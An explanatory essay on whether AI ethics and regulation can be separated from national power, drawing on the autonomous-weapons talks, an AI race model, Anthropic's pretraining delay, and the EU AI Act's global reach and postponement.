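# Whether ethical and regulatory disputes over AI can be separated from national power and security

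## What would it mean to separate AI ethics from national power?

Governments argue about what people may use artificial intelligence (AI) for, how safe it has to be, and who may regulate it. They also compete through AI for military strength, wealth and influence over one another. Scholars and diplomats disagree about whether anyone can separate the arguments from the competition, partly because "separate" can mean several things.

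A proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons involves both ethics and national power. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* applies the term to any weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. The person who launches one does not pick the particular target and may not know when or where the strike will fall. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules for such weapons. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the parties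 ended the week by promising to work on a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding.

The ICRC sees this ban as, among other things, a moral limit. It argues that handing life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of the people who use the weapon and the human dignity of the people it strikes.

An engineer could read the same rule as a product standard at its strictest, banning weapons that are too unreliable to field. The US already has such a standard, though it stops short of a ban. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that binds the American armed forces, requires designs that leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon against enemies who adapt to it. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended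 must break off or request operator input. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, apart from some defensive and non-lethal systems. Half of the Red Cross proposal is also an engineering standard, since the ICRC (2026) would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The other half would prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly, however reliable they are.

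A military planner may see the ban as a handicap. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary on the American position, lists the arguments that US delegates repeat at every session. One is that fixed standards of human control would weaken forces whose adversaries don't accept the same limits. An operator who has to control everything by hand reacts too slowly to a fast attack.

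Each camp draws on more than one of these readings. The same American delegates make a moral claim when they argue that accountability must stay with human beings, and in a 2024 submission the United States argued that international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs the conduct of war, already supplies the necessary prohibitions. The Red Cross also makes a security argument when it lists the danger of conflict escalation among its concerns.

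How much a ban would handicap an army also depends on how it is drafted. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s. Because the Harpy targets radars and not people, the Red Cross text would probably regulate its area of use, duration and supervision rather than ban it outright. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can reportedly fly a whole mission alone, but by the company's account a human operator makes the final decision to strike. A ban would be only a small handicap to an army for as long as it wanted to keep that practice anyway.

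### Norms, regulation, security and power

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for states or companies, whether or not it is written into law. The expectation that a person should approve each lethal strike is a norm even in countries that have signed no agreement requiring it. Regulation is narrower, consisting of rules that a recognised body adopts to steer conduct. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman et al., 2023) places such rules on a scale from hard law, meaning statutes and treaties, to soft law, such as guidelines, recommendations and technical standards, some of them written by private bodies.

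National security is the protection of a state's survival, territory and political order against threats. National power is a state's ability to get its way with other states by military, economic or rule-making means. A state can gain one without the other, though people often conflate them. If two rivals both keep an accident-prone weapon off the battlefield, both become safer without either gaining power. If the rest of the world adopts one country's technical standard, that country gains power, though it may face the same dangers as before. Much of the argument depends on relative gains, which are what a state gains or loses compared with a rival rather than its own absolute benefit.

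### Four claims of separation

Someone who holds that AI ethics is separable from national power might be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

The conceptual claim is that people can state the dispute without mentioning power. A simple test is to swap the countries. The dignity argument against autonomous weapons is the same whether the weapon is American, Russian or Brazilian, but the handicap argument makes no sense until someone specifies who complies and who does not. Much of the weapons debate passes this test. Moral arguments from consequences are harder to separate from power. If a ban bound only the states that keep their promises, and an aggressor won a war as a result, the deaths and the loss of freedom would matter morally, but nobody could explain how they came about without mentioning power.

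The causal claim, that the dispute would end the same way if no power were at stake, is much stronger. Geneva looks like evidence against it, since large arms producers led the opposition, and ABC News described Russia and the US as wanting more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. But Britain, France and Germany also have large arms industries, and according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) they proposed negotiations that would leave open whether the result was binding, which is close to what the meeting adopted. The votes in favour are not clear evidence of ethical motives either. The seven countries that called for negotiations on a rulebook (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) are not leading military powers, and a country with few such weapons gives up little by forbidding them. Since nobody can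 observe how the same conference would have ended without the arsenals, the causal claim is hard to prove and nearly as hard to refute from a single vote.

Lawyers tend to mean something more modest by separation, which is that different rules and bodies can handle ethical and security questions. To some extent this already happens. The weapons talks take place under an arms treaty, while UNESCO (the UN's cultural and scientific agency) and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) have issued general principles for AI. Tallberg and colleagues call this a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution, and suggest that the zero-sum logic of military rivalry may apply less to civilian uses. Drafters can always limit what a rule covers. The American directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. But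 such limits may not hold in practice, because so much AI is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications.

The final claim is diplomatic, that states can settle ethical disputes over AI without settling disputes over national power. Two features of the Geneva talks count against it. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so each of the states with the most to lose from a rule can block it. And before the meeting, a senior Western diplomat told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking, a dispute with no direct bearing on the weapons. Still, states that agreed on little else did adopt a two-year mandate.

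Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Showing that military interests shaped the Geneva text weakens the causal claim but does not affect the conceptual one. If two rivals sign a safety agreement for entirely selfish reasons, the diplomatic claim holds in that case and the causal claim fails. Legal separation is still possible in both cases, because a parliament can assign hiring software to a labour inspectorate whatever its motives.

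### Three ways a norm can bear on security

It also helps to ask how a norm comes to touch security at all. There are three routes.

A norm for AI can be tied to national power and security in three ways. It may prevent a security harm, such as an accidental escalation between two armies. Obeying it may make a state weaker or stronger relative to a rival. Writing it gives its author leverage over others. According to Tallberg and colleagues, the EU has tried to use its market power to set an AI standard that could become global, as it had done earlier with its data protection law. The wording of military rules can also give a state leverage. The Lieber Institute commentary reports that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It adds that American positions shape the doctrine of allied forces, so the choice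 of phrase may matter well beyond the treaty.

These tests give very different results for four kinds of AI rule. Deepfakes are fake images, audio or video made with AI. A bias audit checks whether hiring software disadvantages groups such as women or older applicants. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The entries below are judgements about the usual case, and particular laws may differ.

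| Norm | Is the harm a security harm? | Does compliance change relative power? | Does writing the rule confer power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling deepfakes | Sometimes: a forged military order is, most fraud is not | Very little | Some, if one country's labelling format becomes the world's |
| Bias audits in hiring | No | Very little | A little, through foreign firms that want access to the market |
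| Safety tests for frontier models | Yes, where testers check for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Possibly, if tests delay one country's developers more than a rival's | Yes, since the author decides what counts as safe enough |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Partly: escalation is, the affront to dignity is not | Yes, most directly of the four | Yes, since the wording decides which arsenals escape |

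Hiring audits and weapons limits fall roughly where one would expect. Deepfake labels are harder to place because the same label works against both swindlers and foreign intelligence services, and the rule need not specify which. For frontier models, the answer in the middle column depends on how much each test costs and how much delay it causes.

No entry in the last column is a plain "no", because any rule that a large economy adopts can give it some influence over foreigners who want to sell there. If a single route were enough to make a norm inseparable from power, every AI norm would be inseparable, including hiring audits, and the word would no longer distinguish one norm from another. Degree therefore matters, and so does the particular claim that each route puts in doubt. A security harm need not involve rivalry. Two hostile governments may both want developers to check whether a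 model helps terrorists build a biological weapon, and neither has to mention the other in giving its reasons. The compliance route is more troublesome for the causal and diplomatic claims, because it gives a state grounds to resist a rule whose purpose it accepts. The authorship route leads to disputes in which all sides want a rule but each wants its own version adopted.

### Realists, liberals, constructivists

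Scholars from three schools of international relations expect different outcomes from such disputes. Realists argue that because no authority stands above states, governments must put survival and power first and watch closely whether other states gain more than they do. They expect international rules to reflect the balance of power, so a norm that seriously harms a strong state's interests will probably end up weak or unsigned.

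Liberal institutionalists reply that states often share interests and build institutions to overcome obstacles to cooperation, such as missing information and doubts about whether others will keep their word. On this view, two rivals can compete over AI and still both gain from a common rule if it suits the problem.

Constructivists hold that history, norms and ideas shape what governments see as their interests. They pay attention to "norm entrepreneurs", the campaigners and officials who promote a new standard until states treat it as normal.

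Tallberg and colleagues treat power, interests and ideas as explanations that researchers can combine, and the Geneva talks give that approach some support. Realists can point to the diluted text, institutionalists to a mandate that every party accepted, and constructivists to how even opponents of a treaty defended themselves by appealing to humanitarian law and human judgement.

Much of this rests on an older distinction between high politics, which covers matters vital to a state's survival, above all military security, and low politics, which covers economic, cultural and social affairs. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) traces the debate over this distinction. Classical realists ranked high politics above low. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, liberal critics of that ranking, argued that economic interdependence links the two, so cooperation on routine matters might spread to security matters.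 Kenneth Waltz, himself a realist, called the distinction "misplaced" because states use economic means for military ends and military means for economic ends. His objection applies equally to sorting AI rules into civil and security categories, which draws much the same distinction.

The political scientist Tom Casier, whose 2020 study Max builds on, argues that high and low politics are categories that politicians apply, and that no issue belongs to either by nature. A hiring audit is low politics as long as governments treat it as routine. It can become high politics if they present it as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, which scholars call securitization. Casier's evidence came from relations between the EU and Russia, where trade, energy and educational exchanges continued while security relations broke down. In his account, conflict spreads to such fields mainly when leaders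 choose to extend it, for example by imposing sanctions. Two years after the study appeared, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the EU then cut most of its purchases of Russian gas.

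## When does a safety rule cost a country power?

A safety rule can reduce a country's power if it slows that country's developers more than it slows foreign ones, even when compliance is cheap. An expensive test that delays every developer in the world by a month leaves their ranking unchanged, but a much cheaper one that only one country requires might change it.

### Relative gains

Governments sometimes refuse rules that would make them better off when a rival would gain more. Suppose two hostile states, A and B, consider a rule that developers must test new models for help with building biological weapons. In made-up numbers, each state would gain 10 units from added safety, but A would lose 2 units to testing and B would lose 6, perhaps because B has fewer people who know how to do it. A would end up 8 units better off and B 4. Both governments would sign if they looked only at their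 own gains. But B may still refuse, because A would gain 4 units more and might later turn that surplus into weapons or economic pressure.

The rule's value to B can be modeled simply as B's gain minus *k* times the difference between A's gain and B's, where *k* is how much B minds falling behind. If *k* is 0, the rule is worth 4 and B signs. If *k* is 1, it is worth 4 − 4 = 0, and if *k* is above 1, B prefers no rule. *k* is probably close to zero between allies and high between two great powers that might go to war.

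Fear of cheating is a different objection. The American delegates in Geneva who warn about adversaries that don't accept the same limits fear that only one side would keep the rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Washington has rejected a global pause on AI development, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore it. Inspections could in principle deal with cheating, but they wouldn't answer B's objection, since B expects A to obey the rule in full, and they might even add to it. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, by the Russian scholars Pomozova and Litvak (2025), argues that states avoid binding AI treaties because they fear that competitors would benefit from the verification regime. A state with more advanced laboratories presumably has more to lose from letting inspectors in.

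### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a leader can choose and still win a very simple race, in which several teams, either companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a capability, which is a random number from a fixed range, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

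A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

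Suppose two countries know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for the leader and 0.6 for the rival, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The rival can beat that only with a safety level below 0.3, so racing is worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth exactly 0.3 (a 60% chance of success, at half value), so the rival has no reason to race. If the leader chooses 0.8 instead, its score drops to 0.1 and the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.5. Racing is now worth almost 0.5 to the rival and standing aside only 0.4, so it races. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to race is its lead divided by the enmity, which in this example is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

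| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues don't include a regulator, but one can use their payoffs to work out the effect of a one-sided rule. If the leader's parliament required a safety level of 0.8 in the same example, the rival would win the race by choosing a level just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to just over 50%. If the rule bound both countries, the rival could no longer undercut the leader, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20% or less. Both would be better off, but the leader would gain twice as much as the rival, so a government worried about relative gains might turn down such a bargain.

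Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race in their model more dangerous. With two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any capability, including its own. It is about 67% if every team knows all the capabilities, because a leading team cuts its precautions when it knows a rival is close behind. The researchers add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements.

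The model is deliberately simple. It omits refinements such as imprecise information about capabilities, enmity that varies between pairs of teams, and a race that unfolds over time. A reader on LessWrong, in the thread *ai arms race*, proposed adding a government regulator and suggested that developers may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. In the model, nobody can steal or imitate the leader's work, and the race ends for good when someone wins. The most important assumption for regulation is that every unit of safety reduces competitiveness by a full unit. If precautions reduce it by less, a leader can take more of them before losing its lead.

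### Does regulation forfeit the race?

Opponents of AI regulation in Washington often say that it would let China win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the United States should win by innovating faster and not burden its developers with European-style rules, and the large AI companies have made similar arguments in their lobbying. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three assumptions in it, all of which must hold for the argument to work: a burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

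Abiri cites figures from 2025 as evidence against a lasting lead in AI. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to how easily AI spreads, as researchers change employers, companies publish many of their models, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fast.

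Those percentages would exaggerate the convergence if the tests had become too easy to tell the best models apart. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging all past models by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is a product of its era. Measuring the gap in days avoids part of the problem. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back to the day a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models' lag behind closed ones at about 4.4 months in September.

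Raschka's figures for earlier releases suggest that the gap has narrowed but not disappeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its launch in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. So Abiri seems to be right that any particular advantage lasts only months. But by the time a rival matches one American model, an American company is usually selling a better one. The overall lead can last for years if American companies keep releasing better models. This is a better argument for speed than the one Abiri attacks, because it doesn't require anyone to pull permanently ahead.

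Whether a safety rule weakens a country also depends on how its rivals catch up. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said that Chinese developers were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that the company asked for tighter export controls. If distillation is an important way to catch up, a leader gains less from skipping safety tests than it seems to, because rivals also copy the product it releases sooner.

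Abiri's evidence on the burden of rules comes mostly from industries other than AI. After American laws gave the Food and Drug Administration fixed deadlines and clearer procedures, its median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A British scheme that lets firms test financial products under supervision cut the time to market authorisation by 40%. Both examples compare a good procedure with a slower one, so neither shows that a reviewed product arrives sooner than an unreviewed one would. Abiri also concedes that bad rules can do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

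China is a more relevant case. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for generative AI services, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators completed one. Later reviews were quicker, and by March 2025 China had registered 346 services. Abiri rightly uses this history to show that American developers are not racing an unregulated opponent. But it also shows that a safety review can last twice as long as the gap that Raschka measured. The effect on relative power depends on the difference between the two countries' delays.

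The assumption about security is the hardest to test. Its defenders start from the old idea that a much stronger state can deter attack without fighting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may simply hand it to authoritarian powers, though he also called building it too fast reckless. Abiri replies that racing spreads dangerous capabilities to everyone within months, beginning with tools for cyberattacks and propaganda, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody fully controls. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

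Whether a safety rule weakens a country probably depends on what the country would otherwise do with the time. Abiri grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority were enough to secure critical infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence. Three months might be long enough to repair weak points in a country's computer networks before an enemy has equally good tools for attacking them, but it is too short to build a fleet. If AI speeds up AI research, a short lead could grow into a long one, and that possibility is the main reason to take the pro-speed argument seriously despite Abiri's figures.

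### Six weeks against three months

Anthropic has provided a case for checking how large these costs are. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. He still rejects a full halt, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

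Six weeks is about 45% of the 93-day lead. If all the leading American developers lost that much time twice while everyone else carried on, the lead would shrink to nine days.

This comparison is rough, and most of the corrections make the delay look smaller relative to the lead. The 93-day figure depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka also counts only publicly available models, and points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between open and closed models is only a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States, since Chinese companies can keep their best models closed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American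 companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead of that length.

A later start to pretraining does not delay everything else equally. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the postponement affects an unreleased generation, not current products. Other research at the company continues, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. That would be 2% or 3% of the lead instead of 45%. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would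 have barely slowed it down. However, Rojas reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, which may slow it down for longer than six weeks.

A company can also lose its lead without weakening its country's. Amodei says that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic slows down, OpenAI or Google may take its place and the United States loses little. The country's lead would shrink if several of them slowed down together, which is now plausible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the industry might have to pace development.

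ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Whether it also gives up more of the lead depends on whether rivals have sped up as much.

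Lifland thinks the delay is far too short, because he believes that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he concludes that the United States probably can't reduce the risk that far without an international agreement. This applies the race model's formula to a real case, in which the lead is too short to allow the slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires.

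### The "ethics gap"

Militaries have a similar argument about what is often called an "ethics gap", the disadvantage a force with scruples has against one without them. The American delegates in Geneva make a version of this argument when they say that human operators react too slowly. Pomozova and Litvak write that leaders must choose between self-restraint and pursuing dominance by any available means. They quote Russia's national AI strategy, under which spreading ethical norms "should not hinder the pace of development".

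The usual reply to the claim that safety rules weaken a country is that an army needs weapons it can rely on. Pomozova and Litvak themselves write that nobody can guarantee that AI systems will obey their commanders until researchers solve the "black box" problem, which is that people can't see how a system arrives at its decisions. A drone that attacks its own side is a military failure as well as a moral one. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires tests against enemies who adapt, which a commander with no interest in ethics would also want. Officers are likely to leave a weapon unused if they expect it to misfire, and allies may hesitate to connect their own systems to it.

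Russia is weak evidence that a country can get ahead in AI just by lacking scruples. It ranked 19th for infrastructure and 39th for research in the 2023 Global AI Index. Sanctions and a shortage of computing power probably explain its low rankings much more than ethics does. Pomozova and Litvak add that qualitative studies rate Russian specialists highly, especially in military work. China's strict rules for generative AI are not good evidence for the opposite view, because they apply to products for the public and we can't infer from them how much restraint the Chinese army shows.

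I think the two sides are partly talking about different rules. Requiring a weapon to hit what its commander intended makes an army stronger, at least once the testing is over. A ban on targeting people takes away an option however well the weapon works, and requiring human approval slows every engagement. Even a reliability requirement can weaken an army in wartime, because testing delays new weapons. An army under attack might sensibly prefer a drone that fails one time in five today to one that fails one time in fifty next year.

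### Costly, neutral and useful rules

A safety rule reduces a country's power when it slows the country's leading developers more than it slows their rivals, and the difference is large compared with the lead. If the United States alone put every new model through a six-month review like the one ERNIE Bot had, and developers could do nothing else in the meantime, a three-month lead would be gone before the first review ended. The lead must also be useful in a conflict; otherwise, losing it reduces prestige and sales but has little effect on power. A rule for armed forces weakens them when it forbids something effective that the enemy continues to do.

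Many rules have little effect on national power. Bias audits for hiring software don't affect the work that determines which country leads in AI. Safety tests put a country at little disadvantage if they run alongside other work or if rivals have to carry out similar ones. A country without a frontier developer has no lead to lose, though it may lose some investment. A country can also be so far ahead that a rule doesn't change the outcome. In the race model, this happens once the lead is as large as the enmity between competitors, and the leader can then take full safety precautions without losing.

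A rule can add to a country's power if it makes systems more dependable or stops rivals from stealing them. Protecting model weights is probably the clearest example. It takes time and money, and it was one of Anthropic's two reasons for the delay. But a rival that steals a finished model's weights catches up immediately instead of over months. If six weeks of security work prevents such a theft, the country that waited ends up further ahead than if it had hurried.

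## Is writing the rules for AI a form of national power?

A country gains power by writing a rule if foreigners lose more by ignoring the rule than by following it. The country may even accept a rule that slows its own developers to gain this influence. European policymakers hoped the EU's AI law would bring such influence, and critics of China think Beijing had a similar hope when it launched an international AI organisation in July 2026.

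### A common standard, but whose?

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied how states came to share rules for radio, telephones and satellites. In his view, the main difficulty was choosing among several workable agreements, all of them better than none, because each favoured different states. Institutionalists, by contrast, stress missing information and fear of cheating.

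Suppose the EU and the United States each choose a format for the safety reports that AI developers must file. In made-up numbers, the payoffs might be:

| | US uses the European format | US uses the American format |
|---|---|---|
| **EU uses the European format** | EU 3, US 2 | EU 0, US 0 |
| **EU uses the American format** | EU 0, US 0 | EU 2, US 3 |

Both sides prefer either shared format to a mismatch. Once they share a format, neither gains by switching on its own, so there is no need for inspections to catch cheating. They disagree only about who gets the payoff of 3. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive coordination game. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light*, recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used such games to argue that power shapes social rules more than most economists think.

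Each side's power depends on what it would get without an agreement. If the American market were large enough for the US to get 2.5 by keeping its own format alone, the US would never accept the European format for 2. The EU, which would still get 0 alone, would adopt the American one. If both could get 2.5 alone, each would keep its own format. Compensation can sometimes make a deal possible. If each could get 2.2 alone, neither would adopt the other's format for 2, but a payment of 0.3 from the side whose format was chosen would leave that side with 2.7 and the other with 2.3.

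Krasner's history fits this fairly well. Before the 1970s, allocating radio frequencies caused little conflict because states mainly wanted to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone. New technologies then made who got what matter more, and relative bargaining power largely decided the result. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. No common rules emerged, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

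### Market size and the Brussels effect

In economic regulation, a country's bargaining power may depend most on the size of its market. Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* that great powers dominate global rule-making because foreign companies need their customers. In Cato Unbound (2007), he named the United States and the EU as the two governments whose rules others would follow, and called agreement among the great powers both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation.

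Genetically modified crops show what happens without such agreement. American and European farmers, companies and consumers had too much invested in their own systems to change, so each government kept its rules and promoted them in friendly international bodies. Other countries split between the two sets of rules. Drezner also expects campaigners to win less than they seem to. For example, in 2001 they helped secure an international declaration that loosened patent rules for medicines, but the United States then tightened those rules again through trade deals with individual countries.

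A large market can also export its rules without any negotiation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. According to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, her theory originally explained why businesses so often comply with EU requirements. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and if making one product for all markets is cheaper than making several, it sells the European version everywhere. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf distinguishes this voluntary adoption from cases where the law requires foreigners to comply. Other governments may also copy the law's text.

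Whether one country's rules spread to others depends on how much it costs companies to make different versions. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, relay an argument by Christoph that AI differs from data protection in this respect. To obey the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and write the full risk assessment only for Europe. In the table's terms, a mismatch costs little, so there is less pressure on anyone to adopt another country's format.

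Frontier models may be an exception. Schwab and colleagues also cite Iradukunda's reply that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market costs too much. If so, companies that sign the code would follow it worldwide. That seems plausible for precautions that developers build in during training, but much less so for paperwork.

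### What the AI Act has exported

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses, such as rating citizens by their behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including tools that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It sets separate requirements for general-purpose models and exempts purely military systems. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* reported that some European policymakers spoke of a race to regulate AI, but predicted only a limited "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond its borders.

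That prediction has held up well so far. In 2025 CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed laws resembling the EU's AI Act and that Norway, which is outside the EU, was incorporating the Act into its own law. Brazil and Canada had drafted similar bills but not passed them. Britain, Japan and Singapore preferred lighter rules. South Korea borrowed the Act's language of risk and transparency, but its law requires no outside audit and caps fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. The EU's maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover, or €70 million for a company with annual sales of €1 billion.

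Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mapped provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen covered at least three of the four areas examined, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The Act also made "general-purpose AI" a legal category. Other jurisdictions have therefore adopted the EU's terms much more widely than its legal obligations.

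Counting laws misses some of the EU AI Act's influence. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which draws on evidence from four African countries, points out that European clients may write monitoring or information requirements into contracts with foreign suppliers. A supplier may have to meet these requirements to keep the business, even if the Act doesn't apply to it. Such clauses impose far less than the whole law, but they can still extend European rules to people who had no vote on them.

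### American pressure on European rules

A state with a large market can also use that market to resist foreign rules. In November 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on changes to their digital laws. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* adds that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had told diplomats to lobby against those laws, and that the US government had reportedly considered sanctions on European officials who helped draft them.

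The threats continued in 2026. In June President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). Members of Congress asked for an investigation of two European laws, the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest technology platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which governs online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days later, Trump announced an investigation over fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). In October the US repeated its warning about steel, this time demanding softer enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

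Washington has directed most of these threats at competition law, content rules and taxes, and fewer at the AI Act. The EU has resisted some of this pressure. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, opened three investigations of cloud services under the Digital Markets Act the day before it proposed to delay the AI Act. By late November 2026, European leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026).

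### Why did the EU postpone its own rules?

On 27 July 2026 an amendment to the AI Act came into force, six days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It delayed those duties until 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical equipment. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the delay for a broad pause. The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

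In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council justify the amendment by saying that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance harder than expected. This is a serious reason, because a company can't easily prove that its hiring software is safe enough before anyone has specified how to test it. Even Wójtowicz (2026), who sharply criticizes the amendment in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, agrees that the standards were late.

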